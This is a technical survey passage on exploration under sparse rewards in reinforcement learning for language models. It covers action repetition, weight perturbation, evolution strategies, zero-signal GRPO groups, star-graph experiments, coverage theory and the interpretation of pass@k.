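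For example, a game-playing agent using epsilon-greedy exploration takes a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. If there are $A$ possible actions, the probability of taking a particular sequence of $k$ actions through random choices alone is $(\varepsilon/A)^k$. Changing $\varepsilon$ scales the probability of every such sequence by the same factor, so it can't favour the ones that lead to a reward.

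Dabney and colleagues changed exploration so that the agent picks a random duration as well as a random action, and repeats the action for that long. The probability of a duration of $n$ steps is proportional to $1/n^2$, so most runs are short but a few are very long. In their tests on a chain of states, runs that were always short rarely reached the larger rewards, and drawing evenly from a huge range of durations left the agent exploring almost all the time. Some models of animal foraging also mix many short moves with a few long ones.

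In a 20-row version of DeepSea, the grid in which only an unbroken run of moves to the right reaches the chest, independent random moves succeed about once in a million attempts. With durations drawn as above, about 3 percent of runs last at least 20 steps, and half of those go right. An agent that explores this way from the first step therefore needs one lucky draw instead of twenty, and reaches the chest about once in 64 attempts.

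Dabney and colleagues found that the method improved exploration in DeepSea, in an open grid, and in two control problems with sparse rewards. On 57 Atari games, it raised the median score of an agent called R2D2 from 16.4 to 17.8 times human level. The average shortfall from human performance across all the games fell from 0.102 to 0.077. A curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for unfamiliar screens, often did better on the hardest games but lowered the median to 11.1.

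The method relies on an action having roughly the same effect everywhere. When the researchers varied which button moves the boat right from cell to cell, repetition did no better than ordinary epsilon-greedy. It also wastes time when an agent runs into a wall, and ends the attempt early if there is a trap in the way. For a language model, repeating an action would mean writing the same token again and again. What should persist is an approach to the problem, which no single token represents. (Multi-step actions persist too, and it takes separate experiments to tell whether choosing among them adds anything to persistence alone.)

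### Perturbing the weights

Adding noise to the model's weights and keeping that noise fixed while the model writes can make an approach persist. The sampler still draws each token at random, but always from the same slightly changed model. If the change makes proofs by induction more likely, it can raise the probability of both the first mention of induction and each later step that depends on it. Weight noise can also change how the possible next tokens rank by probability, which temperature can't do.

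A hypothetical calculation shows why persistent noise could matter. Suppose one perturbation in a hundred raises the model's chance of making each of three rare decisions correctly to 50 percent, while the rest leave it at 1 percent. Averaged over perturbations, each correct choice comes up about 1.5 percent of the time. If the choices were independent at that rate, all three would be correct about three times in a million attempts. With persistent noise, all three are correct about once in 800 attempts, because the same perturbation makes all of them more likely. Nobody has measured how often real perturbations improve several rare decisions at once.

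Bai and colleagues perturb the weights at the start of each training iteration, generate attempts with the perturbed model, and use the results to update the original one. Because the two models assign different probabilities to the same tokens, the trainer weights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. They compared this method with temperature sampling using pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 sampled attempts is correct.

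On the 2024 AIME, pass@256 was 81.6 percent, compared with 72.7 for the best training temperature and 71.7 for the best test-time temperature. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to coherence over long responses, and note that the gap was tiny on the AMC, where responses were shorter. But temperature already reached 99.9 percent on the AMC, leaving almost no room for improvement. On the 2025 AIME, the gain over the best training temperature was only 0.6 points, although responses were longer than on the AMC. The 2024 AIME has just 30 problems, so the 8.9-point gain over the best training temperature is fewer than three problems.

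The noise also lowered single-attempt accuracy on a 4-billion-parameter model from 33.8 to 31.9 percent, while pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, rose from 72.0 to 72.5 percent. Larger perturbations strengthened this trade-off. An adaptive version, which adds more noise when the model is confident and its answers resemble each other, raised the chance of success in two attempts from 42.7 to 44.1 percent and in 256 attempts from 74.7 to 79.5 percent.

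In that method, all the attempts in a group come from one perturbed model. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested whether using several perturbed models would be better. Their most successful version, C3PO, divides sixteen attempts among four perturbed models and scores all sixteen together. It also adjusts the amount of noise for each weight during training.

| Method | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion |
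|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| GRPO with a rising temperature | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| One perturbed model per update | 42.7% | 46.2% |
| C3PO, four per group | 44.0% | 46.9% |

The figures are single-attempt accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. C3PO improves on plain GRPO by 1 to 1.5 points, with standard errors of about half a point, and the team found that the improvement held over three seeds. Throughout training, there were more problems where only C3PO produced a correct attempt than problems where only GRPO did. On code generation, where the starting model solved 9.5 percent of problems, C3PO solved 15.2 percent and GRPO solved 13.8 percent.

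Persistence alone doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers replaced the adjusted noise with fixed noise of the same overall size, spread evenly over the weights, C3PO performed worse than plain GRPO. Cutting the parameter that restrains the noise to a tenth of its value made training collapse completely. Both teams' results suggest that plain weight noise can lower single-attempt accuracy, even if it makes a large set of attempts more varied.

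Evolution strategies go further and use the perturbations themselves as the unit of learning. The trainer creates a population of perturbed models, scores each one's responses, and moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat F_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the $i$-th perturbation, $\hat F_i$ is its score after subtracting the population mean and dividing by the population standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes this as variation followed by selection. The method doesn't need gradients or a way to assign credit to individual tokens.

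*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results from making random changes to billions of weights, with a population of only 30 perturbed models. The method clearly beat reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target and is rewarded only for the finished response. It also improved every model tested, including some on which reinforcement learning failed. This is evidence that useful variations exist near a pretrained model, but not that they include a solution the model almost never produces. This is because, if all 30 perturbed models score zero, their standardized scores provide no direction for the update, just as in a GRPO group where every response is wrong.

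### What persistence leaves undirected

Persistent noise removes one reason the chance of success decays exponentially, because a single random draw can influence many related choices, which then don't each have to be right by independent chance. It helps most when the required decisions share a cause, such as a preference for one method of proof. If the first decision requires boldness and the second requires caution, a perturbation that favours one may work against the other, just as repeating the same button press fails when the correct button changes from cell to cell.

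Earlier attempts still do little to inform each draw of weight noise. The learner that solves DeepSea in about $2N$ attempts also uses one random guess throughout each attempt, but it draws only guesses that fit the data, so it stops testing what it has ruled out. Bai and colleagues cite theoretical work that treats weight noise as an approximation to this way of drawing guesses. The approximation needs informative data, and a run of zero rewards provides very little. C3PO adjusts how much noise each weight gets, but it keeps no record of which proof methods have failed. Until the first success, each new perturbation may therefore repeat an idea already tried.

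## What happens to training when no attempt succeeds?

When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every reward equals the group mean, so every token has an advantage of zero and a larger learning rate doesn't help. To avoid dividing by a standard deviation of zero, training code either adds a small constant to the denominator or sets the advantage to zero directly.

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model still applies. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that this penalty is all that remains of the objective when the rewards in a group are equal. The reference is usually the starting model, so the penalty has no effect at first. Later, it can pull the model back towards the reference but can't move it towards a solution.

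Failed attempts at the same problem may go wrong in quite different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines eight failed attempts at a problem for which the model could run code. Four used up all 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out of tokens after one failed call. The other three ran code up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a faulty algorithm. A teacher would give different advice in each case, but GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero.

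### How often a group provides a signal

A group in which every attempt succeeds has equal rewards too, so only mixed groups are useful. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the share of groups of size $G$ that are mixed is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

| Success probability | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.997% | nearly 100% |
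| 20% | 58.9% | 97.2% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0004% | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

Suppose each training step uses 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a group of attempts that contains a success appears about once in 1,950 steps. Larger groups, such as the 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath*, don't reduce the number of attempts needed per success. Doubling the group size doubles the chance that a group contains a success, but it also doubles the number of attempts, so each success still takes about a million attempts.

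An estimate based on the average success rate can understate how many groups of attempts provide no training signal. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems with four attempts per question. In one run, 69 percent of 800 groups provided no signal, mostly because every attempt failed. If the model had solved every question at its average rate of about 25 percent, the share would have been 32 percent. It was higher because the model nearly always solved some questions and almost never solved others.

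With groups of four, training raised accuracy only from 25.5 to 28.4 percent, while with groups of eight it reached 81.7 percent. But the two runs also had different limits on response length. The untrained model solved 81.4 percent of a sample of the same test questions under looser settings, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from learning to finish within the length limit and in the right format.

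### Learning from failures alone

One remedy is to score failures as −1 and successes as +1, without subtracting the group mean. Training on an all-failed group then lowers the probability of every response in it. With groups of four, this raised accuracy to 73.8 percent in the same experiment. Nie and colleagues also prove that the average update from all-failed groups is proportional to $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$, so it increases the success probability $p$.

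$\nabla p$ shrinks along with $p$. When $p$ is one in a million, the average push towards success is about a millionth as strong as the update from a successful attempt. Any single group pushes the model away from the failures it sampled, and the freed probability can go to other wrong answers. A 2-billion-parameter model did not improve with this method, which the team attributes to a success probability near zero on most questions. On harder problems with groups of eight, the method did slightly worse than subtracting the mean.

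Another method, RL-ZVP, calculates non-zero advantages from the model's entropy at each token, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). Training can then update the model even when every attempt fails, but entropy can't show which uncertain choice is correct.

### What a lone success teaches

For a group with $n_+$ successes and $n_-$ failures, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the advantages as

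$$\hat A_+ = \sqrt{n_-/n_+}, \qquad \hat A_- = -\sqrt{n_+/n_-}.$$

A single success among sixteen attempts therefore scores $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If its response has 1,000 tokens and only three were rare required decisions, the other 997 get the same score as those three.

But their probabilities don't all change equally. The update to a token's raw score is proportional to the advantage times $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. A token at 1 percent therefore gets an update about a thousand times as large as one at 99.9 percent. This favours the rare required decisions, but an equally improbable odd phrase or pointless detour gets the same update. Further successes are needed to distinguish the required decisions from the incidental ones.

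A lone success may also be a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues classified about 7,400 problems from a mathematics training set and found that 56 percent had answers from a small range, such as whole numbers from −100 to 100. A random guess in that range is right 0.5 percent of the time. If a model reasons its way to the answer once in a million attempts and guesses in the rest, it makes about 5,000 lucky guesses for every real solution. GRPO rewards both equally, so a slight rise in reward above zero may only mean that the model is learning to guess.

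### How rare is too rare?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce an exact line from a film, rewarding only the complete line. To vary the line's starting probability, they fine-tuned copies of each model before reinforcement learning, making the line more likely in some and less likely in others.

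| Model | Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Boosted | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Boosted | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |

Each figure comes from 10,000 samples, so 0.00 percent means the true rate is below about 0.03 percent. Qwen2-7B made little progress for 40 training steps before it converged. The results don't establish a general threshold, because on one AIME problem a model that started at 3.9 percent reached only 10.2 percent.

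### The star-graph experiments

Some methods for sparse rewards are designed to get more information from each attempt or to make attempts more varied. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested three of these methods, alongside ordinary training, on a task the starting model never solved.

The model is given a star-shaped graph, in which several branches leave a central node, and has to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. In one small example, the connections are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, and the model has to find a path from 97 to 252. The answer is 97, 81, 252. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each, and the reward is 1 for the exact path and 0 for anything else.

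A model that works backwards from the destination never has to choose a branch, and one that picks its first step at random is right one time in ten, so the number of branches alone can't explain a success rate of zero. The model must also find each connection in a jumbled list, follow a chain without inventing nodes, and go back if it reaches the wrong end.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, with five attempts per question. They used a temperature of 0.6, which makes exploration harder because it lowers the probability of unlikely options. In a two-way choice, an option with a 1 percent probability drops to about 1 in 2,100. They limited training to 1,000 iterations or 24 hours, and trained the two slowest methods for about five times as long as the others.

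All four methods stayed at zero on the hard graph. They all succeeded on an easier graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20 percent. At that rate, about two-thirds of groups of five attempts contain both successes and failures. Because the methods worked on the easier graph, a basic programming error is an unlikely explanation for their failures on the hard one.

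**Dr. GRPO**, the ordinary method in the comparison, is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With no successes, it had no signal.

**VinePPO** scores each step in a response by comparing the success rates of fresh continuations from just before and just after it:

$$\hat A_{\text{step}} = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}.$$

Prakash and Buvanesh used three continuations for each estimate and also tried more. None succeeded at any point in training, so every step's score was $0 - 0 = 0$. Splitting a response into steps produces more scores, but they carry information only if some attempts succeed. On the small graph, where some did, VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO.

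**Progress rewards** make the same comparison with a different model, called the prover, and add the resulting step scores to the score for the final answer. The standard prover takes the best of four attempts by the starting model. The starting model couldn't solve the hard graph either, so the step scores were also zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers, which could solve the hard graph about 65 and 85 percent of the time. With these provers, about 50 and 60 percent of the step scores, respectively, were non-zero, but the model being trained still failed. Its responses often broke down into repeated words or characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model. A strong prover may be able to finish from a point where the weaker model can't, so rewarding the model for reaching that point may not help much.

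A non-zero score can also be noise. Suppose a prover succeeds 65 percent of the time whether or not the model takes a certain step. Success rates estimated from three tries before the step and three after will still differ about two-thirds of the time. Taking the best of four attempts makes such differences rarer, but the share of non-zero scores still doesn't show how much of the signal was useful.

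**Best-of-N-aware training** aims for at least one success among $N$ attempts, in the hope of encouraging variety. Unlike the other methods, it penalizes failures even when there are no successes. Prakash and Buvanesh set $N$ to 8 and weighted each failure by

$$g^- = \frac{N\,(1 - p_{\text{fail}}^{\,N-1})}{1 - p_{\text{fail}}^{\,N}},$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that an attempt fails.

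Training still became unstable with the weights capped at 3. Even on a graph with five branches of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO could solve, the responses grew longer and filled with repeated characters. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

They blame weights that become very large as the failure rate approaches 1. But in their formula, the weight on failures stays between 7 and 8 at every failure rate, and only the weight on successes grows without limit. A more likely explanation is that the model received strong penalties with no successes to balance them, so it moved away from its usual responses without moving towards a correct one.

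### Easier graphs that help, and easier graphs that don't

Changing the training data did work. When the researchers mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of five-branch, five-node graphs, Dr. GRPO learned to solve about 85 percent of the hard ones. One of the provers trained only on the five-branch, five-node graphs and still solved 65 percent of the hard ones. Much of what the model needed therefore transferred from a task where it could already earn rewards.

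Two other mixtures failed. With two-branch, five-node graphs, the model often checked only two branches before it answered, even when the graph had ten. With five-branch, two-node graphs, it learned to look up a single connection and showed no sign of backtracking. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about one half, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

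The five-by-five graphs require the model both to check several branches and to follow each for several steps. Each unsuccessful addition let the model skip one of these. A mixture of all four sizes also worked, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which easier tasks will help. But that mixture included the five-by-five graphs, so it doesn't show whether a model can combine two skills it learns separately.

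Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier graphs teach groups of related actions, such as following a branch to its end, so that the model then searches among these skills and no longer among individual tokens. That fits their results, but they didn't test it separately. They used one model and one artificial task, and the remedy requires an easier version that the model can sometimes solve. (Curricula that gradually lengthen a task, and step-by-step rewards from outside checkers, are other ways to supply early successes.)

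### No successes yet, or no chance of success?

A sample with no successes doesn't prove that the success probability is zero. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a star graph with 25 branches and a 20-node path. Before training, the model failed all 16 attempts at each of 50 questions. Even with 800 failures, its average success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent.

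Ordinary reinforcement learning stayed near zero for about 250 steps, or about 64,000 attempts at 256 per step, and then began to improve. If the success probability had stayed at one in a million, the chance of even one success in that many attempts would have been only about 6 percent, so the model was probably succeeding far more often than once in a million attempts.

The initial failures more likely came from mistakes in tracing the long path than from a tendency to pick the wrong branch, to which the team attributes them. The graphs are random, so a habit unrelated to the destination would still pick the right branch about 4 percent of the time.

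Tiwari and colleagues got a reward sooner by also rewriting the model's instructions during training. A separate, more capable model read the failed attempts, worked out where they went wrong, and proposed better instructions. Rewards appeared by about step 50, after roughly 21,000 attempts, including those used to test the instructions. All the failed attempts received the same reward, so finding the useful information in them required reading the text.

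### Detecting and filtering failed groups

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the base model, and the checker gave no partial credit. Verma's remedy was to start with an easier task and increase the difficulty. The guide recommends checking that early groups contain both successes and failures, and deciding before launch when to stop a run that produces none.

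Such a stopping rule needs a generous limit, since the 25-branch run spent about 250 steps near zero before it learned. Ruling out simple causes first also helps. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every response before it was complete. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3 percent were cut off, and the reward came close to its maximum.

To spot the problem, Verma logs the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score, and counts all-wrong and all-right groups separately. A model can still learn when the share of all-wrong groups is high. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics, about 70 percent of steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma nearly stopped the run. But the model was learning from the mixed groups in the remaining steps, which had an average reward of 0.48.

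Trainers can also filter out groups in which all the scores are equal, since these provide no signal. *DRIFT* (2026) treats questions with a success probability between 20 and 80 percent as medium difficulty because at least 83.2 percent of their groups are mixed, which corresponds to eight attempts per group. DAPO skips groups with equal scores and samples more until the batch is full, but the trainer still has to generate the skipped groups. With sixteen attempts per group, filling one place in the batch takes about 108 attempts when the success probability is 1 percent, and about a million when it is one in a million.

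## How far can training go beyond what the pretrained model already produces?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples, so its reach depends on how much probability the base model already gives to good complete answers. Theorists call this coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of the target policy's probability for a response to the base model's:

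$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the target policy $\pi^*$ almost always gives a certain answer and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million.

The objective subtracts a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for differing from the base model, so the target policy may give a rewarded response a probability well below 1. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and has a base probability of one in a million. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy gives that response 99.8 percent of the time, and the coefficient is about 998,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the response only 2.2 percent of the time, and the coefficient is about 21,600. A stronger penalty lowers the coefficient by keeping the target closer to the base model.

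### Few scores, but many samples

Foster and colleagues consider learners that can obtain responses only by sampling them, either from the base model or from adjusted versions of it. They prove that on some problems such a learner must draw at least about $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples, or a number exponential in $1/\beta$ if that is smaller, unless it scores a large share of all possible responses. In the proof, one good response is hidden among many. An adjusted model produces it only if the adjustment is in almost exactly the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. Otherwise, the learner must sample from the base model until the response appears.

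The number of responses that need a score can be much smaller than the number sampled. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a linear function of $d$ known features of the response, so each score carries information about unscored responses. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model and, in its first phase, requests scores only for a pair whose features differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of scores grows roughly with $d^2$ and doesn't depend on coverage, while the number of samples still grows with the coverage coefficient. This saves a lot of work if an expert has to grade each proof, but much less if an automatic checker can do it with little compute.

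A second algorithm explores step by step, which can greatly reduce the number of samples it needs. That number depends on token-level coverage, the largest ratio of the target policy's probability to the base model's for a single next token. If the base model picks uniformly among four options at each of ten steps, and the target always picks the right one, sequence-level coverage is 1,048,576 and token-level coverage is 4. A step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof.

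This gain requires two more assumptions. The learner must be able to restart from any partial response, which is easy with a language model. The best policy must also have a simple form at every token, in which how promising each continuation is depends linearly on the features of the partial response. A linear reward for the finished response does not guarantee this. In effect, the features must provide the guidance that a pass-or-fail score does not. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

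### The base-model barrier

Training is more limited when the reward only confirms an exact answer. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies linear autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time but learn only the weights on a fixed set of features. Each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens, with $k$ options for each token. The paper assumes a margin condition, which means that some setting of the weights scores every correct next token at least $\gamma$ above the alternatives when the earlier tokens are correct.

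Suppose the base model gives the correct response a likelihood of at least $\alpha$. A variant of policy gradient can then raise the expected likelihood to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. No method can do much better in the worst case. The cost is manageable at a likelihood of 1 percent and about ten thousand times higher at one in a million, if $1/\alpha$ is the larger term.

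To extend this from one prompt to a whole set, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile. For a base model $q$ with correct responses $y^*(x)$, it is

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : \Pr_x[\,q(y^*(x)\mid x) \le \alpha\,] \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The quantile is the lowest likelihood that remains after setting aside the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Suppose a model gives the correct response a likelihood of at least 1 percent on nine-tenths of prompts and one in a million on the other tenth. The quantile is at least 1 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ but one in a million at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Reducing the error to 15 percent therefore takes fairly little training, while reducing it to 5 percent takes much more because the model must learn to answer some of the hard tenth.

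If the base model does no better than uniform guessing on the remaining prompts, the likelihood there is $k^{-N}$, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with length. The paper also proves that better pretraining can't always avoid this. For any pretraining method that produces a model of this kind, there is some distribution of problems on which the quantile stays at $k^{-N}$ until the method has seen about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples. With somewhat more examples than that, ordinary supervised training reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$, so reinforcement learning can add little.

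That is a worst case, in which the model either reliably answers a question correctly or does no better than guessing. Real models fall between these extremes on many questions. A large gain like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on the 2024 AIME is possible when the base model already succeeds occasionally on many questions.

### What process rewards change

In the same model, process rewards make the worst-case number of queries grow linearly with response length instead of exponentially. The learner can check after each token whether the response so far is right. If a complete attempt fails, the learner rebuilds the response from the start, trying tokens at each position until one passes the check. This reduces the worst-case number from about $(k^N + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to about $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. For ten tokens with four options each, the first term falls from 1,048,576 to 40.

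The base model can also be much weaker, because it only needs to give each correct token a reasonable chance when the earlier tokens are correct. Estimating a reward from outcome scores may not give the same benefit. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie showed that the estimation can take only polynomially many samples, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that finding a good response may still take exponentially many queries to the estimated reward.

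They compared outcome and process rewards on an artificial task with 128 tokens and 32 options for each. The prompts clustered around 32 centres, and for four of these the pretrained model gave the correct response a likelihood below $10^{-12}$. They then ran policy gradient for 4,000 steps of 1,024 attempts each. With outcome rewards, none of the four improved and the overall test error levelled off. With process rewards, the average likelihood of a correct response on the four rose and the test error kept falling.

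Outcome rewards unsurprisingly failed on those four clusters, since even at a likelihood of $10^{-12}$ per attempt, the chance of a single success in about half a million attempts was below one in a million. Yet $10^{-12}$ is far above the likelihood under uniform guessing, which is about $10^{-193}$. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 81 percent on average would have a likelihood of about $10^{-12}$ over 128 tokens. A whole response can therefore be too unlikely to sample even when most of its tokens are likely, and process rewards help most in this case.

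The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, its features are fixed, so training can only reweight them. Training a full network also changes the features, so progress on one question can help with another in more ways, as when easier star graphs helped a network solve hard ones. Second, each prompt has only one correct response, whereas a language model can word the same proof in many ways, and training depends on their total probability. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave noisy data and learned process rewards to later work.

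Outcome rewards can also mislead training when they aren't rare. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices among simple tasks. If the base model is poor at the later steps, a correct early step may not lead to a correct answer often enough for training to favor it, and the model can settle on a worse strategy. The paper proves that this can happen even with very simple combinations of tasks. A model can also earn rewards consistently while relying on incorrect intermediate steps.

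### Do trained models solve anything new?

The theory suggests that training mainly raises the probability of answers that the base model already produces. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each question. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and they also tested code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than the trained model did.

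For example, suppose a base model solves each of 100 questions in 5 percent of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 80 percent on 90 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 10. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5 to 72 percent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 percent to 90.

Yue's team tracked one such change by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

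| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the training problems themselves, single-attempt accuracy in this run rose from 9.9 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 percent, mostly after step 150. But in a comparison of six training algorithms, all six ended with pass@256 slightly above the base model's on MATH500, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test.

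The questions that each model solved provide more direct evidence. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and when the researchers read the reasoning on 25 very hard school-level problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

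Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model can already produce the trained model's solutions, because it gives them low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is per token, on average, so it is a poor test for rare required decisions. Three choices with a probability of 1 percent each make a 1,000-token solution a million times less likely than if those choices were certain, but raise its perplexity by only about 1.4 percent. The analysis also covered only two problems.

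Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. The stronger model's solutions can contain steps that the smaller model would hardly ever sample, so the smaller model doesn't have to find them by chance.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

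A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible response has some chance of appearing. A LessWrong commenter makes this point in *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* and concludes that turning a success in an enormous number of attempts into a success on the first try is a significant achievement. Researchers still often describe a solution that the base model never produces as "outside its support", which in mathematics means that its probability is zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use the term for responses that the base model is hardly more likely to produce than uniform guessing is.

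However, the sampler can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. In its tests, Yue's team sampled at temperature 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. If a wrong token has 99 percent and the right one has 1 percent, this filter removes the right one, and no number of attempts will find it. The team sampled at temperature 1 during training, so the tests may understate what either model can produce during training.

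Pass@k also depends heavily on the choice of $k$. For a question with success probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Success probability | Pass@256 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 92% | 99.997% |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies a common rule for interpreting such results. If single-attempt accuracy rises but pass@k at large $k$ does not, training has only shifted probability among answers the model could already produce. If the model can now solve previously unsolved problems with the same number of attempts, training has extended its abilities.

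This rule can err in both directions. A base model with a 0.1 percent success rate fails all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time, so if training then raises that rate to 50 percent, the ability looks new. The rule can also miss a large gain. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a hundredfold improvement and makes a first success in training far more likely, but it adds only 2.5 points to pass@256. A fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cuts pass@256 from 92 to 23 percent, although the model can still produce the solution. If a random guess is right 0.5 percent of the time, guessing alone gives a pass@256 of 72 percent.

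### Selecting a strategy or building one

The sharpening view is that training concentrates probability on good answers the model could already give. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work by Karan and Du in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model, without any reinforcement learning, matched or beat the trained model. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides a controlled case, using an invented arithmetic with relabelled numbers so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. It can solve either kind by working forward or backward, but working forward suits the first kind and working backward suits the second.

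The researchers first taught the model one or both methods on problems of two to five steps, then trained it with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps.

| Methods taught | Accuracy on the easier problems before GRPO | Accuracy on the harder problems after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model that started with both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. The models that started with one method got better at it but never developed the other, even though they already earned rewards on both kinds of problem. A shortage of rewards therefore can't fully explain why no new method appeared. The models were small and trained for at most 1,000 steps, so these results don't rule out a new method appearing in longer runs.

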